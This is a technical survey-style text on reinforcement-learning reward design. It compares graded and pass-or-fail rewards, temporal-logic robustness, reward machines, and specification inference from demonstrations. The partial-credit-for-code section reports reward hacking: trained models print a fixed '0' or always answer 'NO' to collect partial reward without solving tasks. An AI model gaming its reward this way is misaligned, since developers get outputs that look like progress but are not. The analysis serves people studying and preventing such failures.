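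Potential-based hints have no effect in the usual training of language models. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and normally gives each answer a single total reward. Because all the answers start from the same prompt, the hints add the same constant to every total, which cancels out when GRPO compares each total with the group average. Partial credit for whole answers can therefore affect GRPO only by changing the goal. Hints can affect training only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

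### Temporal-logic robustness as a reward

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses both kinds of grade. A temporal behaviour tree combines formulas of signal temporal logic into a larger task, with nodes for "first this, then that", "at least *M* of these", "any one of these" and repetition. After every step, the method computes the tree's robustness value for the run so far, and the agent's main reward is the change in this value.

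These changes add up to the final robustness value, which the method does not reset to 0, so the main reward makes robustness the goal. A second reward term tracks progress on each branch of an "at least *M*" node. This term drops to 0 at the end, so it guides learning without changing the goal.

They trained agents on a grid with lettered cells and on a flat surface where the agent controls its acceleration. Each method had two million steps of training and 20 repetitions. These are the average shares of test runs that satisfied the whole specification:

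| Task | Reward of 1 on completion | Robustness reward | Behaviour tree with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: reach a cell | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: reach red, then blue | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: do that three times | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Grid: reach a cell and avoid obstacles | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Surface: reach a point | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Surface: reach a point and avoid hazards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

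The curriculum trains the agent on parts of the tree before the whole. On the sequence tasks, adding it to the robustness reward does not improve results. The robustness reward alone works far better than a single reward on completion, because an agent that wanders at random rarely completes a sequence but often gets closer to the next cell, which raises its robustness reward.

The robustness reward failed completely on the last task. The value of "always avoid the hazards" depends only on the worst moment of the run, so once the agent has entered a hazard, nothing it does later can raise the value, and it gets no reward for leaving. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty for every step inside a hazard. The success rate was 0.37 with the penalty but no curriculum, and still 0 with the curriculum but no penalty. Even the full method was unreliable. Of its 20 agents, 8 satisfied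 the specification in at least 90% of test runs, 2 never satisfied it, and the other 10 fell in between.

The pure hint mattered much less. The main experiments left it out of both avoidance tasks, the only ones with an "at least *M*" node. Including it raised the success rate from 0.85 to 0.89 on the grid and from 0.64 to 0.70 on the surface, but both gains were well within the variation between repetitions.

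A reward that describes the intended goal more faithfully can be harder to learn from. The main experiments did not discount changes in robustness, although the learning algorithm used a discount factor of 0.995. When the researchers used 0.995 for both, which follows the theory more closely, success on the surface with hazards fell from 0.64 to 0. One possible reason is that over 300 steps this discount shrinks the final robustness value to 22% of its size, while penalties early in the run count almost in full.

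Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that in a deterministic environment where a run with a positive score (final robustness minus penalties) is possible from every starting state, the policy with the highest return always satisfies the specification. They point out that this result does not hold when outcomes are random. For example, a policy that passes with a margin of 1.0 in 60% of runs and fails by 0.01 in the rest has an average robustness of about 0.6, while a policy that always passes with a margin of 0.1 averages 0.1. Maximising average robustness therefore selects the first policy, even though it fails in 40% of runs.

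Another graded reward does not require evaluating the formula during training. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) first compute a tube, a region that moves over time and is narrow enough that any run staying inside it satisfies the formula. The reward is highest at the centre of the tube and falls with distance from it. They demonstrate the method on simulated versions of a wheeled robot, a cart with a pole and a spacecraft, but report no success rates and do not train another learning method for comparison.

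The cart briefly left its tube during the two seconds when it had to be in its first target region. For box-shaped tubes like this one, the reward adds up the margins in all dimensions, so with equal weights, being 1.0 inside in one dimension outweighs being 0.2 outside in another. Jagabathula and colleagues consider the controller's smooth recovery an advantage, since some analytical controllers fail completely outside the tube, but they acknowledge that leaving the tube even briefly could cause a collision.

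### Reward machines: frequent feedback without grades

A reward machine tracks the stages of a task and can give a reward at each one. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) built one with clocks so that it can also enforce deadlines. They tested it in five simulated control environments, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. In the simpler task, a chosen position had to exceed 3, then drop below −3, while staying within the range from −6 to 6. The harder task also required the position to return to the middle within 30 steps after each visit to a target.

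For comparison, they trained agents on the robustness value at every step, giving each agent either a record of past positions or a network with memory. Agents trained with the reward machine did better on the simpler task in four of the five environments. On the harder task, the robustness-trained agents did substantially worse than on the simpler one, while those trained with the reward machine still reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates.

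This doesn't show that graded feedback is worse than pass-or-fail feedback, because the methods also differ in memory. The reward machine gives the agent the time remaining, whereas the other agents must infer it from past positions. A better test compares two versions of the reward machine, one that scores each condition 0 or 1 and one that gives partial credit near a threshold. In the graded version, a position 0.3 past the threshold scores 0.3, and a position 1 or more past it gets full credit. The two versions generally had similar satisfaction rates, but the graded version usually passed with larger margins.

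Both versions reward the agent at every step while it satisfies the specification, so the 0/1 version gives frequent feedback even without grades. In many comparisons, the graded reward arrives often while the pass-or-fail reward arrives once at the end, so part of the benefit credited to grades may come from timing.

A stage reward can also help an agent that would otherwise never finish. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) trained agents to pick up a key and then open a door in a grid world, five times for each method and grid size. On a 12 by 12 grid, agents with a reward machine finished in 27 steps on average. With the usual reward for opening the door, the average was 926 steps, and the average reward of 0.20 is consistent with one success in five attempts. On a 7 by 7 grid, both methods did equally well.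 The reward machine also gave the agent information about which stage it had reached, so the improvement can't be attributed to the stage reward alone.

In their next task, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to region A and then to region B. It earned 1 per step for staying upright, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Going to B was still the best policy, but the reward near A was high enough that some agents stayed there and never learned to go further. They collected a total of about 800, compared with about 3,000 for those that finished. When Gómez Ruiz and colleagues ended any run in which the cart stayed on the left side for too long, all ten agents learned the full task.

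### Partial credit for code

For code, the most natural grade is the fraction of tests passed. A developer who already runs all the tests can get it with little extra work. In GRPO, it also provides a signal when every program in a group fails, as long as some pass more tests than others.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewarding the fraction of tests passed with an all-or-nothing reward, using the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Under GRPO, the fractional reward performed clearly better early in training, but its lead shrank over time. By the end, the model trained with it was slightly more likely to pass all the tests in a single attempt, but less likely to do so at least once in several attempts. Partial credit thus sped up early learning but let the model solve few additional problems, as only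 97 training tasks were solved under one reward and not the other.

Other comparisons disagree:

- *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports that the raw fraction on its own did worse than GRPO with outcome rewards, especially on harder benchmarks. Weighting the tests by difficulty did not fix this. Both versions improved when combined with an advantage for the whole run, but still did worse than the paper's own method, VeRPO, which calibrates the weights further.
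- *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) finds that its graded reward beat a 0/1 reward with each of three sets of training tests.
- *FLARE* (2026) compares rewards for agents that edit whole software repositories. Adding step scores from a language model to the final verdict raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks. These scores judge the agent's steps, so they may contain information that test results don't.

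The studies use different models, tests and graded rewards, so they can't show which kind of feedback is better in general. The negative results concern the simplest graded reward, which uses the fraction alone. *FLARE* and the better variants in *Beyond Binary* give partial credit but also keep a signal for the overall outcome.

Using the raw fraction of tests passed as the reward is risky in GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards within the group and so can make a small reward count as much as a large one. If one of eight programs passes a single test and the others pass none, that program gets the same advantage as if it had passed every test. Squaring the fraction makes no difference in such a group. If a problem asks for YES or NO and one test expects NO, a program that always prints NO can earn this advantage.

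Rewarding a program just for running is easier to game. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 is for passing tests. A program that only prints "0" therefore earns 0.6, the same as the average for serious attempts if half pass every test and half crash.

*Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment with partial rewards in which Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained to solve programming problems in the language Lua. The model received a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The partial rewards grew faster than the full ones, and the trained models did worse than the comparison model on two test sets. They often produced a so-called "draft" that ignored the problem, for instance by printing a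 fixed "0".

On a hard problem, printing "0" can earn more than an honest attempt. Suppose an honest attempt passes 5% of the time, crashes 40% of the time and gives a wrong answer the other 55%. It earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.16 on average, while printing "0" earns 0.2. Under this reward, an honest attempt earns more than printing "0" only if its chance of passing is more than a quarter of its chance of crashing. The advantage of printing "0" is therefore greatest on problems the model can hardly solve, which are the ones for which designers add partial credit.

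More informative feedback can also take too much computation to be worthwhile. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tests Monte Carlo rewards, which estimate how promising an unfinished answer is by sampling ways to complete it. With the same number of training updates, they scored 1.5 points higher than outcome rewards in one study. In another, low-weight versions were equivalent to outcome rewards within 3 points. But the sampling uses computation that could go to additional ordinary attempts, and Monte Carlo rewards did worse than outcome rewards per generated token or hour of computing time.

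### How much checker error training tolerates

Both signals come from checkers that make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*, regardless of what the answer looks like. A policy that is right with probability *p* then earns an average of

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

As long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, a policy that is right more often still earns more reward. With error rates of 20% in both directions, the reward gaps between policies shrink to 60% of their true size, but the policies' ranking stays the same. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports an earlier experiment that fits this result, in which random errors of up to 20% in coding tests lowered performance by only about one point.

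Real checkers don't make random errors. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge medical, legal and financial answers against rubrics. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with different judges, then had three expensive models score the results. They also used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, to measure how well each training judge agreed with the expensive ones.

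A judge's agreement with the expensive judges was a useful but unreliable guide to how well it would train a model. On the full medical test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as judge and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed better with the expensive judges. With Gemma 4 26B as judge, it scored 0.45. Gemma's grading cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the expensive judges.

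A bad judge can still make a model worse. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the weakest judge, which had an F1 of 0.54 on the hard medical tasks, scored well below where it started. Gemma 4 26B and the untrained Qwen3 8B had nearly the same F1 on those tasks, about 0.76. But training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best models, while the Qwen model trained with its own untrained version as the judge fell below its starting score. The result presumably depends on whether the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors, which F1 on fixed answers doesn't measure.

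Plesner and colleagues ran no controlled repetitions, so small differences between judges may be chance. They also chose to recommend Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, and never trained a model with any of the expensive judges. The study supports trying a cheap judge but doesn't show that every cheap judge will work well enough.

Grading with a rubric can reduce random error because it averages many verdicts. With 12 equally weighted criteria and independent mistakes, the random error in the average is about 29% of the error in a single verdict. The advantage disappears if the judge makes the same mistake on every criterion, for example by giving credit for confident phrasing.

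### Pass-or-fail rewards and confidence

An all-or-nothing reward gives a model no reason to admit doubt. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore ask the model to state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. With *c* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

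*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If a model's answer is correct with probability *p* and it reports confidence *q*, its average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For a given *p*, the reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*², so the model still benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A model that is right half the time averages 0.25 if it reports 50% confidence and 0 if it reports 100%. Damani and colleagues report that ordinary pass-or-fail training made models' confidence less accurate, while this reward improved it without lowering the share of correct answers.

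The exact form of the added grade matters. Suppose the designer instead adds the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Honest 50% confidence then earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns a higher score of 0. Both formulas reward honest confidence for a given answer, but only the squared one also reliably rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right.

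### Scoring the finished agent

Graded and pass-or-fail scores can also rank the same agents differently when developers evaluate them. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) compared ways of controlling the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter. In one scenario, the airspeed had to stay within 3% of its target for the last six seconds. A controller with a simple limit on throttle changes passed 19 of 20 runs, with an average robustness value of 0.021. A controller that also predicted upcoming violations passed all 20, with a slightly lower average of 0.020.

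One run out of 20 could easily be chance, but the example shows how the orders can differ. A few comfortable passes can raise the average robustness by more than one failure lowers it. (For a harder scenario, Beirami and Islam report that both controllers averaged 0.017 while passing 15 and 19 runs. The figures for 15 passes can't be right under the paper's definitions. The tolerance there is 2%, so no run can score above 0.02, and 15 passes with five failures average less than 0.015.)

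Evaluators can publish both the pass rate and the average grade, so readers can decide for themselves how much an unfinished program is worth. Of the coding strategies at the start of this section, the risky one has a pass rate of 0.5 and an average grade of 0.5, while the steady one has a pass rate of 0 and an average grade of 0.8.

### Which signal to train with

Pass-or-fail feedback is the better default when the agent already succeeds fairly often and a near miss has little value. If one attempt in four passes, about 90% of groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures. Partial credit then adds little useful information, and it gives the agent new ways to earn reward without finishing the task.

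Graded feedback is worth the risk when the agent almost never succeeds by chance and the grade keeps rising on the way to success, as the distance-based grade does in the grid sequences. The designer should look for places where the grade stops rising or where an agent could settle, such as the moment after a safety violation or a highly rewarded halfway point. If the learner assigns credit to individual steps, a potential that returns to 0 at the end of each episode can supply graded feedback without changing the goal. If it scores whole answers, the designer can give the grade a small weight or switch to pass-or-fail rewards once successes are common.

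Treating the grade as the goal is reasonable if it roughly matches how much partial success is worth to the user. A museum robot that shows visitors eight rooms out of ten has done most of its job, but an all-or-nothing reward would score it the same as a robot that showed them none.

It always helps to record the pass rate separately during training. In *Agnostics*, the partial rewards rose faster than the full ones well before anyone tested the finished models. A developer who sees the two curves diverge can stop and check the agent's output.

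## Telling a preference from a requirement in demonstrations

Suppose the hospital has no formula for its robot, only recordings of porters steering it by remote control. In every recording, the robot stays at least 1.5 m from people. The porters may have been following a rule, or they may have left extra space because there was room. The recordings look the same either way, but in a corridor too narrow to keep that distance, the robot should wait if the distance is a requirement and go through if it is only a preference.

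### Scoring a rule against random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues infer a Boolean specification by choosing the candidate that best explains the demonstrations. To do this, they need the probability that someone with task φ would produce a given trace. They use the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probability distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond what is known, in this case how often the demonstrator satisfies φ.

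Let *p* be that frequency, and let *q* be the chance that an agent choosing its actions at random would satisfy φ. The probability of a trace is then its probability under random actions, multiplied by

*p*/*q* if the trace satisfies φ, and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it does not.

The factor is the same for every satisfying trace, so only chance events in the environment can make one more likely than another. The model therefore assumes that the demonstrator does not prefer any way of completing the task over another.

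Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate *p* as the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ. The score per demonstration is

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. With *n* demonstrations and equal prior probabilities, the probability of φ is proportional to *e*^(*nD*). A rule scores well if the demonstrations usually satisfy it and random actions rarely do. The rule "do anything" scores 0 because random actions always satisfy it. The formula alone would give a rule and its opposite the same score, so the method also excludes any rule that the demonstrator satisfies less often than a random agent would.

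They tested the method on the charging robot. The requirements to recharge and avoid lava were given, and the method had to infer from five demonstrations that the robot must not recharge while wet. A small grammar generated 930 candidates for this extra rule, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The slowest step is calculating *q*, which takes about 0.4 seconds per candidate, but the algorithm can skip many of them. If every trace that satisfies one rule also satisfies another, and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule always scores at least as high. The algorithm therefore calculated *q* for only 172 candidates, and it found the intended rule in about 95 seconds.

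### How a habit becomes a rule

The property that speeds up the search also makes the method prone to misclassifying habits as requirements. The following example is not in the paper but applies its formula to invented figures for the hospital. Suppose 20% of random runs keep at least 1.0 m from people, 5% keep at least 1.5 m, and all ten of the porters' recordings keep at least 1.0 m.

If all ten demonstrations also keep 1.5 m, the tighter rule scores ln 20 per demonstration and the looser one ln 5. The difference is ln 4 per demonstration, so the tighter rule wins by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If only eight keep 1.5 m, the tighter rule still scores 1.91 nats per demonstration, against 1.61 for the looser one, and wins by about 19 to 1. The method then treats the other two demonstrations as mistakes by the porters.

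The method is right to conclude that something beyond the 1.0 m rule influenced the porters. If they had cared only about that rule, about a quarter of their runs would have kept 1.5 m by chance. But the list of candidates does not include "1.0 m is required and 1.5 m is preferred". The same maximum-entropy principle can score this possibility if the model uses three groups of traces instead of two:

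| Runs that keep 1.5 m | Odds for "1.5 m required" against "1.0 m required" | Odds for "1.5 m preferred" against "1.5 m required" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 9 of 10 | about 2,100 to 1 | about 6 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 | about 19 to 1 | about 40 to 1 |
| 7 of 10 | about 1 to 3 | about 250 to 1 |

The evidence for a preference comes from the exceptions. All of them fall within the 15% of random runs that come closer than 1.5 m but still keep 1.0 m. If 1.5 m were required and the exceptions were mistakes, they could be any of the 95% of random runs that come closer than 1.5 m. Each exception therefore favours a preference by 95 to 15. The preference model has an extra number to fit, which explains some of its advantage but probably not odds of 40 to 1.

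If the demonstrations contain no exceptions, no number of them can show whether the demonstrator was following a requirement or a preference. A learner that considers only requirements will confidently mistake a preference for a requirement. If it considers preferences too, it avoids that false confidence but still can't tell which explanation is right.

The mistake is serious in a corridor where nobody can keep a distance of 1.5 m, because the learned rule then doesn't rank passing at 1.1 m above passing at 0.2 m.

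### Later versions of the method

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) corrected how the model handles chance. In the original model, the demonstrator chooses actions as if it knew in advance when it would slip, so an unlucky failure looks deliberate. The newer version uses causal entropy, so each choice depends only on what the demonstrator could have known at the time.

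One test used a grid where the agent slips to the left with probability 1/32. One of the six demonstrations failed because the agent kept slipping and couldn't dry itself in time, and nobody labelled it as a failure. The full task still came first among the eight candidates. Its log-likelihood was 27 above that of random behaviour, compared with 15 for the runner-up, which left out the lava rule. In another test, the only demonstration was a failure. The original model ranked the true task last, below even random behaviour, while the causal version made it more than three times as likely as the alternatives.

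The causal version can therefore account for an exception as bad luck, such as someone stepping out in front of the robot. But it still has only two levels of reward, so it can account for a porter's deliberate choice to pass at 1.1 m only as a lapse. When the environment is deterministic, both versions make all satisfying traces equally likely, and the hospital calculation is unchanged.

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for a list of candidate specifications. Its algorithm looks for a trace that would make the demonstrations less surprising if it were relabelled as a success or a failure. It then searches for small automata that fit these hypothetical labels, and repeats. The prior favours automata with short descriptions.

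In their example, wind pushes an agent into water, and the agent then visits a drying tile instead of going directly to the charger. This detour is less surprising if the direct route counts as a failure, so the algorithm labels the direct route a failure. The algorithm learned from two demonstrations that the agent must visit a drying tile between water and the charger. When it already knew the rest of the task, it needed only one unfinished demonstration and found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds.

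This reasoning has the same weakness, because an agent that merely liked to be dry would take the same detour, and the algorithm would again label the direct route as a failure. A preference for short descriptions doesn't help with the porters either, because "at least 1.5 m" is no longer than "at least 1.0 m". Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if two tasks lead to very similar behaviour in an environment, demonstrations there cannot separate them without strong priors or other information.

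### Learning preferences as probabilities

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, learn a task and the preferences within it together, and let the user write the safety requirements separately. They represent the task as a probabilistic automaton, where the probability of a trace is the product of the transition probabilities along its path. They treat more probable traces as more preferred because they assume that people demonstrate preferred behaviour more often.

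In one of their examples, an underwater vehicle must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, but preferably the shipwreck first. A trace that passes through empty water, the shipwreck, empty water and the fish has probability 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.0192.

The learning algorithm arranges the demonstrations in a tree and counts how many follow each branch. It then merges points from which the demonstrations continue in similar ways, and turns the counts into probabilities. It can apply the user's safety formula either by removing unsafe traces at the end and rescaling the remaining probabilities, or by blocking any merge that would mix states with different safety histories. In a test on the charging robot's task, the average error in the probabilities was 0.00165 with removal at the end and 0.000074 with restricted merging.

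From 1,000 demonstrations of the underwater task, the algorithm recovered the correct automaton, with every probability within 0.02 of its true value. The planned route visited the shipwreck first. When the researchers moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck, the new plan visited the fish first, which the task allows. A specification that treated the usual order as a requirement would have ruled out the new plan.

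Watanabe and colleagues also used the five demonstrations from the 2018 experiment. Learning took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with the 95 seconds reported in 2018, though the two methods search for different things and ran on different computers. The learned automaton correctly required the robot to dry itself before charging. It also required the robot to reach the charger one step after leaving the drying tile, because every demonstration that visited the tile happened to do so.

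Watanabe and colleagues call this a bias in the samples and suggest adding more demonstrations if the demonstrator did not intend the rule. They explain that the 2018 method avoided it because its grammar had no "next step" operator and so could not express the rule. A grammar that included distances would not have prevented the same mistake with the porters' habit.

The amount of merging also affects which requirements remain in the learned automaton. With more aggressive merging, the automaton required only that the robot reach the charger. The safety formula fixed this, but it already stated that the robot must avoid lava and, after entering water, must not charge for ten steps unless it visits the drying tile. The user thus supplied most of the rule that the 2018 method had inferred. This is reasonable if the user knows the requirements, but it avoids the problem of finding them in demonstrations.

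With the automaton, a planner can trade preference against energy cost. The preference cost of a trace is the negative logarithm of its probability. In a version of the underwater task where the fish move, one strategy guarantees an energy cost of at most 40 and a preference cost of at most 40.72, while another guarantees an energy cost of at most 59 and a preference cost of at most 20.01. In 1,000 simulated runs in which the environment moved randomly, every run completed the task within its guaranteed costs.

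### Whether frequency measures preference

The underwater test does not show that frequency is a good measure of what people prefer. The researchers drew the 1,000 demonstrations from the true automaton, so the preferred order was more frequent by construction. With human demonstrators, frequency depends on several things besides preference.

How often a demonstrator chooses an option depends partly on how often it is available. If a porter usually takes the left corridor because beds often block the right one, the counts will wrongly suggest that the porter prefers the left. Counting only the trips when both corridors were free would remove this error, but the recordings must then show which corridors were free on each trip.

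Another is the layout of the place where people gave the demonstrations. In the underwater example, every step through empty water multiplies the trace's probability by 0.8. If visiting the fish first has the remaining starting probability of 0.05 and the two orders are otherwise alike, visiting the shipwreck first is three times as probable for routes of equal length. Five extra steps through empty water multiply the probability by 0.8⁵, or 0.33, which slightly more than cancels that preference. The demonstrator never chose this trade-off between visiting order and route length. It depends on how much empty water the demonstrations happened to cross, and the planner applies it even in places with different distances.

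How often someone chooses an option also depends on how consistently they act on their preferences, not just on how strong those preferences are. Someone who slightly prefers the left corridor but always acts on that preference will take it every time, while a distracted colleague with a much stronger preference may take it only 80% of the time.

Finally, the automaton accepts every demonstration as a success. Watanabe and colleagues gave a robot arm nine demonstrations of building an arch: five were fast, three took 1.4 times as many actions, and one very bad one took three times as many. The arm learned to build the arch the fast way. Frequency was a good guide to preference here because even the very bad demonstration built the arch. If a porter had once nearly hit somebody, that run would also count as acceptable but rare, unless the safety formula excluded it.

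Exceptions are therefore less preferred successes under the probabilistic automaton, whereas under the 2018 method they can only be mistakes. If eight of ten porters' runs keep 1.5 m away, either reading of the other two can be correct, and the counts alone do not show which. If all ten keep 1.5 m away, the automaton may have no path for a closer run, which would make the habit a requirement under this method too.

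### Evidence that can separate the two

Prior knowledge can help only if it is strong. To outweigh ten demonstrations with no exceptions, the hospital would have to believe, before seeing any recordings, that the 1.0 m rule is over a million times as likely as the 1.5 m rule. With 20 demonstrations, the figure is about a trillion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia regard good priors as essential to avoid overfitting, but few people hold beliefs that firm about a distance. When the designer knows that a rule isn't a requirement, a practical alternative is to leave it out of the candidates.

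Demonstrations are much more informative where the preferred option is blocked. Suppose the porters also drive through a corridor too narrow to stay 1.5 m from people, and keep 1.1 m away instead. If 1.5 m were required, every run there would fail, so the maximum-entropy model would predict random behaviour. If 20% of random runs there keep 1.0 m, each new recording is five times as likely under "1.5 m preferred" as under "1.5 m required". Three such recordings give odds of 125 to 1. If the candidates include only the two Boolean rules, it takes nine recordings to outweigh the million-to-one odds from the open corridor.

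If the porters instead wait 20 seconds, we learn only that the distance is worth at least 20 seconds to them. A wait of any finite length could come from either a requirement or a preference strong enough to justify it.

Labels give direct evidence of whether a behaviour is required. If a supervisor marks a run at 1.1 m as acceptable, 1.5 m is not a requirement. Many methods learn formulas from traces labelled as good or bad, and some allow for wrong labels. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, also allow for errors in the traces themselves, for example from a faulty sensor. The user sets a limit *k* on how many true-or-false entries in a trace may be wrong. The algorithm then looks for the smallest formula that fits at least one possible correction of each trace, except for a permitted share of traces that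 it may misclassify. Fahim et al. report that, when the traces are uncertain, their learned formulas match the true ones more closely than those from existing methods.

This tolerance can remove the evidence the hospital needs. Suppose the acceptable run comes closer than 1.5 m at only one recorded step. With *k* = 1, the algorithm can treat that reading as a sensor error, and the run no longer rules out a 1.5 m requirement. Labels also depend on the instructions supervisors receive. A supervisor who marks runs as "bad" because they are unpleasant turns a preference into a requirement before learning starts.

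*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses formulas to rank demonstrations of varying quality and builds a reward from the ranking. It reports better results than maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning in grid worlds and standard simulated control tasks. Their later paper, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), encodes the formulas in a graph and reports that simulated robot arms needed far fewer demonstrations. Both methods start with the formulas, so they help an agent learn from imperfect demonstrations but do not discover what the task requires.

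A ranking made by people would not reveal the requirements either. The order is B, A, C, D whether only B is acceptable, only A and B are, or all but D are. The hospital also needs labels showing which are acceptable, so that it can place the cutoff between A and C.

Pairwise comparisons can supply the weights in a formula, and *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses them to learn preferences over whole formulas. But comparisons have the same gap, since a patient who prefers run B to run A hasn't said whether A is acceptable. One remedy is to include the option of not using the robot. If patients would rather have run A than wait for a porter, but would rather wait than have run D, the limit of what they find acceptable lies somewhere between A and D.

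That line shows what patients will tolerate, which may differ from what the hospital must require. Similarly, asking drivers about rolling stops would not reveal the traffic law.
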